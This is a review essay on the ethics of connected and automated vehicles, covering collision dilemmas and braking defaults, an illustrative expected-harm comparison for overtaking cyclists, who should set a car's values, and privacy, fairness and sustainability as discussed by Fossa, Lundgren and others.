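Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair give public opinion a larger role in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025). They propose comparing what people prefer in well-designed surveys with what established moral theories recommend, and using human rights as a tie-breaker when the result is unclear. On age, for example, the Moral Machine participants favoured the young, but 61.1% of participants chose equal treatment in a smaller study by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray that offered that option. Moral theories also conflict, since a utilitarian may count the years of life at stake while a Kantian rejects any such distinction. Paulo and Kirchmair therefore use the right not to suffer discrimination to settle the question in favour of ignoring age.

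Survey results can change greatly when respondents are allowed to choose equal treatment. When people had to choose whom to save, 79.7% preferred those of higher social status, but only 12.7% did when equal treatment was an option. Paulo and Kirchmair think that the preference for saving the larger group persists even with this option, and suggest that this may be their most important finding. They report that 81.6% of Bigman and Gray's participants still preferred to save the larger group. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary material and found what appears to be the reverse, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment and 17.9% choosing to save more lives. If he is right, Paulo and Kirchmair's case for a rule of saving the greater number loses much of its empirical support.

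Hölzer, a doctoral candidate who also works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, raises technical objections too. Current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. Paulo and Kirchmair set probabilities aside when they defend trolley cases, but insist in their advice to regulators that "probabilities matter".

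Hölzer's own proposal is that a car facing a collision should brake by default. He draws on UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping at SAE level 3. It allows a car to swerve only under three conditions:

- Swerving is at least as safe as braking, both for the car's occupants and for other road users.
- The car will not hit another vehicle or person in its predicted path.
- No vehicle in the lane it enters will have to brake unmanageably hard.

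Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving is less specific. It requires a system to avoid and reduce harm, to put human life first, and not to weigh lives by personal characteristics. Hölzer argues that swerving meets the duty to reduce harm only if the car's software can predict the outcome well enough. A car may hit people it has not detected if it leaves its lane, or roll over if it leaves the road.

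Braking is a sensible default for present vehicles because it lowers the speed of a collision even when it cannot prevent one. But it is not neutral, because the person straight ahead bears the remaining risk. Hölzer recommends braking only until systems can manage the uncertainties of swerving. A rule for emergencies also does not cover the many smaller choices that make emergencies more or less likely.

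### Passing a cyclist

Suppose that a car overtakes a cyclist on a narrow road while traffic approaches in the other lane. Moving away from the cyclist brings the car closer to the oncoming traffic. An engineer could compare two positions by multiplying the probability of each collision by its severity and adding the results:

*expected harm = (probability of hitting the cyclist × severity) + (probability of hitting an oncoming car × severity)*

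The numbers here are invented for illustration and are not Fossa's. Probabilities are collisions per million overtakes. Severity is the average harm to everyone in the collision, on a scale where one death counts as 100. Hitting the cyclist scores 40, and hitting an oncoming car scores 30.

| Gap to the cyclist | Harm from hitting the cyclist | Harm from hitting an oncoming car | Total per million overtakes |
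|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 3 × 40 = 120 | 1 × 30 = 30 | 150 |
| 1.5 metres | 1 × 40 = 40 | 4 × 30 = 120 | 160 |

The sum slightly favours the narrow gap. The difference is negligible for a single overtake, but a fleet repeats the same policy every day. Over 100 million overtakes, the narrow gap would lead to 300 collisions with cyclists and 100 with oncoming cars, compared with 100 and 400 for the wide gap. The choice of gap affects who gets hurt, even though nobody faces a dilemma on any one trip. Bonnefon and colleagues call such cases statistical trolleys.

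The ranking depends on a value judgement about severity. If hitting the cyclist scored 50 instead of 40, the totals would be 180 and 170, and the wide gap would rank first. Crash data can help estimate how often a cyclist breaks a leg or dies, but can't establish how many broken legs are as bad as a death.

The total also leaves out who bears the harm. With the narrow gap, four-fifths of the harm comes from collisions with the cyclist, who gains nothing from the overtake. The passengers gain a few seconds, and the wide gap would make them share more of the danger they create. Someone who thinks people should bear the risks of their own convenience could therefore choose the wide gap despite its higher total. But the people in the oncoming car could fairly object, because they gain nothing either. The car could also wait behind the cyclist, an option the total omits because it does not count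 time.

Some evidence suggests that people consider more than the total risk. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* describes research on where a car should position itself on the road. Most participants understood that the middle position had the lowest total risk of collision, but the researchers concluded that people would accept a higher risk, even for themselves, if fewer people were involved in an accident. This gives engineers a reason not to assume that everyone wants the lowest total risk, though it does not prove that the participants were right.

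### Who should set the values

The legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that a passenger could set to favour protecting other people, to favour protecting the passengers, or to an impartial position in between. The philosopher Jason Millar has also examined ethics settings for automated vehicles. Fossa cites both works in his 2024 paper and argues that users of a fully automated car lose some moral autonomy if somebody else fixes the values that guide it in an unavoidable collision. He presents this as a futuristic case.

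Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that letting users choose the setting would create a prisoner's dilemma, where each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Each passenger is safer with the selfish setting whatever others choose, but if everyone selects it, each faces more danger from all the other cars. Gogoll and Müller therefore favour a mandatory setting. The surveys in which people wanted protective cars for themselves and impartial ones for others suggest that their worry is realistic.

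Manufacturers know best what their systems can do, but they have a commercial reason to favour the people who buy their cars. In *Ethics of Self-driving Cars*, Arfini, Spinelli and Chiffi (2022) propose dividing the ethical choices between manufacturers and buyers. That gives both groups some responsibility, but pedestrians and cyclists also need a say in the risks that other people's cars impose on them.

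This is a reason to involve the law. Himmelreich regards crash behaviour as a political question on which citizens who disagree about ethics need a fair compromise. Santoni de Sio suggests starting from the legal doctrine of necessity, which deals with harm people cause in an emergency to prevent greater harm. Software can leave room for such decisions. Evans and colleagues' method for choosing manoeuvres can accommodate several moral positions, so people can compare how acceptable the results would be.

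The user's claim to autonomy is strongest when the user bears the consequences. A passenger who asks the car to wait behind cyclists mostly gives up their own time, so legislators have little reason to forbid it. A passenger who turns the knob towards self-protection puts other people in more danger without their consent. Legislators could therefore set a minimum level of protection for everyone outside the car, for example through a minimum passing distance, and let users choose settings that protect others more. They would still have to decide how high that minimum should be, and Germany's ban on weighing personal characteristics does not clearly settle how a passenger's life compares with a pedestrian's.

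## Privacy, fairness and sustainability

The data a CAV collects to detect cyclists and leave them enough room also have other uses. Fossa discusses these in the third chapter, "Data-Driven", which treats CAVs as devices that gather and transmit data. He outlines who wants the data, explains what privacy means in this setting, and examines the main risks from philosophical and legal perspectives. He uses two case studies to support his claim that the risks are realistic.

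### What a CAV records and who wants it

Ten Holter, Kunze and colleagues (2022) write in *Responsible innovation; responsible data. A case study in autonomous driving* that automated vehicles can record megabytes of data every second. *Securing Data in Vehicles* divides private data into three groups: the places a vehicle goes, the people in and around it, and the usage logs of shared vehicles. Devices in the cabin may record what passengers do and say. Exterior cameras, radar and laser sensors also monitor people nearby, which *A multinational empirical study of perceived cyber barriers to automated vehicles deployment* calls "proximity espionage".

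Location data can be especially revealing. A few weeks of trips are often enough to work out where a passenger lives and works, and to make a good guess at their occupation and friends. In *On the Limits of the Data Economy*, the philosopher Björn Lundgren (2025) adds that such data can reveal secret lovers, visits to the doctor, and religious or political meetings. He argues that the line between sensitive and harmless data has practically collapsed, because software can infer sensitive data from harmless data. Such knowledge also helps companies and political campaigns manipulate people by fitting their messages to each person.

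Many parties want the data. *Demand-Driven Data Acquisition for Large Scale Fleets* lists insurers, who want to price policies by actual driving, detect fraud and reconstruct crashes; researchers, who study drowsiness and lane changes; and cities, which want to predict traffic. Manufacturers need recordings to train their software and build detailed maps. People may find it harder to see their own data. *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car* (2026) describes a restriction under which only California residents can obtain their driver logs.

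### Privacy on a public road

In *Driving to the Panopticon*, a 1995 article about plans for "intelligent" highways, the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman argued that a car's movements can be private even though anyone can see it on a public road. The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard could watch any cell without the prisoners knowing when. Santoni de Sio (2021) explains in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* that Reiman thought we owe much of our privacy to the fact that our public activities are "dispersed over space and time". If a neighbour sees a woman leave home and a stranger sees her enter a clinic, neither can connect the two, but a company that logs the whole trip can. If she knows about the log, she may stay away from the clinic even if nobody ever reads the log.

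Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting it came from. A police officer who stops a driver may learn the driver's name and address but may not pass them to a company for marketing. Michael Zimmer applied the theory to vehicle communication in 2005. On this view, a CAV may send its position to an ambulance service after a crash but not to the passenger's employer.

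Fossa's chapter cites both Reiman and Nissenbaum, whose theories can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a robotaxi company keeps every passenger's full travel history, with their agreement, and never shares it. No information has left its proper setting, yet one company now holds what used to be scattered among many observers. Reiman's argument better explains why this is worrying. A single disclosure to an employer, on the other hand, involves no mass surveillance, and Nissenbaum's theory better explains what is wrong with it.

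Contextual integrity is also hard to apply to new settings. A robotaxi cabin resembles both a taxi, where a driver can overhear the passengers, and a private car, where nobody can. People have not yet agreed on which norms should apply, and Lundgren worries that norms will loosen as more people get used to sharing data.

### How a car differs from a human observer

In the chapter, Fossa concludes that a philosophy of artificial agency should not rely too much on similarities between people and machines, and that this is especially clear in the case of privacy. This conclusion extends his discontinuity approach from moral agency to observation.

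A simple example supports Fossa. A driver who passes someone outside a clinic will probably forget them within minutes, and cannot search a year of memories for that face. People say that a car "sees" a pedestrian too, but it can store the image, transmit it, and combine it with images from thousands of other cars. Someone who thinks of the CAV as a careful driver will consider how it treats the pedestrian on the road, but may miss what happens to the recording afterwards.

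Lundgren usefully questions this point, arguing that if a company encrypts its data and deletes them once they have served their purpose, it hardly matters whether a person or a machine made the observations. The machine might even protect privacy better, since nobody can order a driver to forget. The important difference is therefore in storage and transmission, not perception. That fits Fossa's conclusion, but it also means that engineers can remove much of the danger.

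### Design

Fossa reviews remedies in design, regulation and education. *Operationalising the Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles. An Engineering Perspective* (Fossa, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2022) gives a detailed example of a design remedy. It develops the function-based method that Fossa later used to study route planning. The method came out of meetings between philosophers and engineers at the Politecnico di Milano. To address privacy, a design team using it asks what data each function processes and where.

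They object that the European report of 2020 largely takes for granted that a CAV must send data outside the vehicle. Processing on board is generally safer, because fewer devices have to keep the data secure, and many functions allow it. Obstacle detection, for instance, does not require a remote server. They therefore propose that whenever a car can process sensitive data entirely on board, it should. Their flowchart comes down to four steps:

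1. List the data processes that pose a risk to privacy.
2. For each one that uses outside infrastructure, ask whether the car could run it entirely on board. If so, move it there.
3. Ask whether engineers can adequately handle the risks that remain.
4. If they can't, leave the sensitive data out and assess what the system loses without them.

Cars could share what they detect, so that one can warn another of a pedestrian hidden behind a van. They could send their camera images to a roadside computer, which would combine them. Alternatively, each car could process its own images and send only the pedestrian's position. The second car needs only that position, so little is lost by not sharing images of the pedestrian's face. However, on-board processing needs more expensive hardware, and mixed solutions are possible.

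Fossa and colleagues list position among the low-risk data that may leave the car, but add in a note that this is problematic. Someone who matches the two ends of a regular commute with home and work addresses may identify the traveller and predict future trips.

The method is most useful where engineers transmit data out of habit or convenience. It helps less with software training, which requires huge collections of recordings that a car cannot process by itself. According to *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car*, this demand for data creates pressure for surveillance beyond any one manufacturer's choices. The flowchart sends such cases to the third step, whose result depends on what counts as "adequately". Fossa and colleagues also limit the tool to data that CAVs need to work, which leaves out advertising and profiling.

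A sound design may also develop privacy and security weaknesses when a prototype becomes a product. A chapter in *Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a collection edited by Fossa and Cheli, is about this problem.

### Regulation, education and the limits of consent

The European report recommends that companies collect no more data than they need, obtain informed consent and give users control. It also recognises that consent is not enough, because pedestrians have no chance to refuse. Lundgren accepts that a CAV must collect some data for safety or to meet other ethical demands, but he goes further than the report by denying that companies or states may reuse those data for profit or surveillance, or collect more for those purposes.

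Lundgren first considers bystanders and argues that if collecting data about them required their consent, nobody could drive, since every driver has to look at people who have not agreed to it. He therefore turns to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that we may expose a person to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Detecting pedestrians to avoid hitting them meets this condition, because most pedestrians also benefit from road transport. Selling the footage does not, because the company profits from a risk that pedestrians bear.

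Lundgren argues that investigators can have limited access to recordings after a crime without general surveillance, in answer to the possible objection that cameras on every street would make pedestrians safer from crime. Opening the data to everyone would not restore fairness, since people with money and technical skill would gain most from it.

Passengers can consent, so Lundgren needs a different argument for them. He points out that data about one person also reveal something about others. A DNA sample carries information about the donor's relatives, and researchers have used some people's Facebook likes to build a model that predicts the religion or politics of others. A series of individually harmless disclosures can also expose a great deal when combined.

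This argument is stronger against companies than against individual consent. One passenger's trips barely improve a model built from millions of trips, so it is hard to say that the passenger wrongs a stranger by sharing the data. The harm comes from the whole collection, which is a good reason to restrict the company that assembles it. Lundgren also chooses not to define exactly what counts as a safety purpose, and companies would have a strong incentive to interpret the term broadly.

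Education can help passengers understand what they agree to. The European report recommends teaching people about data and algorithms, and *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car* proposes universal rights of access to one's data, without which people would have little to learn from. But education doesn't let pedestrians opt out of being filmed by a passing car, so their privacy has to depend mostly on regulation.

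### Fairness

The publisher's description of Fossa's book lists privacy and sustainability among its subjects, but not fairness. His position on fairness is clearer in his papers, mainly where he discusses disabled people. In 2024 Fossa argued that building a truly inclusive car takes more effort and money than selling everyone the same model and praising its inclusiveness as a side effect. A manufacturer that can earn more from the average customer therefore has little reason to build an inclusive car unless law or public funding provides a reason.

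Santoni de Sio explains the European report's warning that companies could refuse some passengers, make them wait longer at busy times or charge them more, either deliberately or because of biased data. For example, a robotaxi company might send few cars to a poor district because past orders there were low. Waiting times would grow, residents would stop ordering, and the new data would appear to confirm the decision. Nobody would have intended to discriminate, and an engineer who checked only the accuracy of the demand forecast would find nothing wrong. The report recommends audits that test what algorithms do in practice.

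Privacy can become a matter of fairness. Lundgren imagines companies offering discounts to passengers who give up control of their data. Poorer passengers would have the strongest reason to accept, so mainly richer people could end up keeping their privacy. This gives regulators a reason to set a minimum level of protection that passengers can't trade away, even if Lundgren's argument about harm to others fails.

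The European report recommends that CAVs adapt to vulnerable people such as pedestrians and cyclists, instead of making those people adapt to new dangers. The aim is equal protection, which may require different treatment. For example, a car might slow down earlier for a wheelchair user, who cannot jump aside. Regulators would still have to choose a measure of risk, since a cyclist and a motorist with equal risk per hour have very different risks per kilometre.

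Treating vulnerable people differently also requires the car to recognise them, and a wheelchair reveals sensitive information about health. The function-based method resolves most of this conflict between fairness and privacy, because the car can process the image on board, slow down for the wheelchair, and delete the image without sharing the information.

The report gives less guidance on access to transport. One of its principles requires equal access to mobility, but its experts list transport accessibility among the problems they did not address.

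### Sustainability

They also left out environmental sustainability, although their principle of beneficence covers the environment. Fossa touches on it in his 2024 paper when he discusses eco-driving, a smooth style of driving that saves energy. He counts driving this way among the moral choices that people hand over to the software. A passenger who cares about emissions may end up in a car that accelerates harder than they would.

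Even if every CAV drove economically, total energy use could rise, because it depends on distance as well:

*total energy = distance travelled × energy used per kilometre*

Suppose, for illustration, that automation cuts energy use per kilometre by 20%. If people then travel 25% further, the saving disappears, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A commuter who moves from 20 to 30 kilometres away from work would use 20% more energy, since 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2.

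Fossa counts the freedom to live further from work among the benefits of full automation, but this freedom is likely to lengthen commutes. Greater personal autonomy can therefore harm the environment, and no improvement in driving style removes this conflict. Robotaxis that drive empty between passengers would also increase the distance driven.

To save energy, a central traffic manager would need to know where vehicles are. Lundgren would allow this if cutting emissions is one of his "other ethical demands", which it plausibly is. But the manager could often use vehicle counts instead of data on individual trips.

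### From vehicles to transport

In a 2024 paper, Fossa criticises the claim, common in companies and universities, that self-driving cars will bring about a moral revolution in transport. He argues that this is misleading because it presents moral aims as easily compatible with commercial ones. Benefits rarely come as by-products, so people have to make them explicit goals from the earliest stages of design, which often means sacrificing other goals. Fossa and Cheli likewise write that society can only achieve the ethical benefits of automation "proactively".

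The word "rarely" is well chosen. Smooth driving saves energy even if engineers want it only for passengers' comfort, and companies have reasons to save on electricity anyway. But a robotaxi company earns more when people travel more, so it has no similar reason to limit distance. Fossa's warning applies best where the public interest conflicts with a company's income.

Fossa concludes that the ethics of automated vehicles belongs within an ethics of transport, because he thinks people may manage the conflict of autonomies better if they consider transport as a whole. Santoni de Sio reached the same conclusion in 2021 by looking at neglected problems. Cars could still go far above the speed limit although engineers knew how to prevent it, and many poorer countries lacked basic measures that would save lives. He found it paradoxical that philosophers debated self-driving cars at length without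 an established ethics of transport, as if they discussed surgical robots without medical ethics. Santoni de Sio's argument is more radical than Fossa's because it suggests that automation may be the wrong place to start.

Such a broad frame may leave engineers with less guidance. For example, a programmer cannot use a theory of just transport to decide how long to keep a camera image. Fossa made a similar complaint in 2025 about the debate on autonomy. The function-based method is his answer, but Fossa and colleagues admit that it presupposes a wider set of values and can miss problems that arise when functions interact.

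A wider view of transport matters more for some problems than for others. Engineers don't need a theory of transport to keep images of pedestrians' faces from leaving the car. They can also reduce the energy a car uses per kilometre, but how far people travel will depend heavily on road pricing, bus services and the location of new housing, which governments and voters decide.
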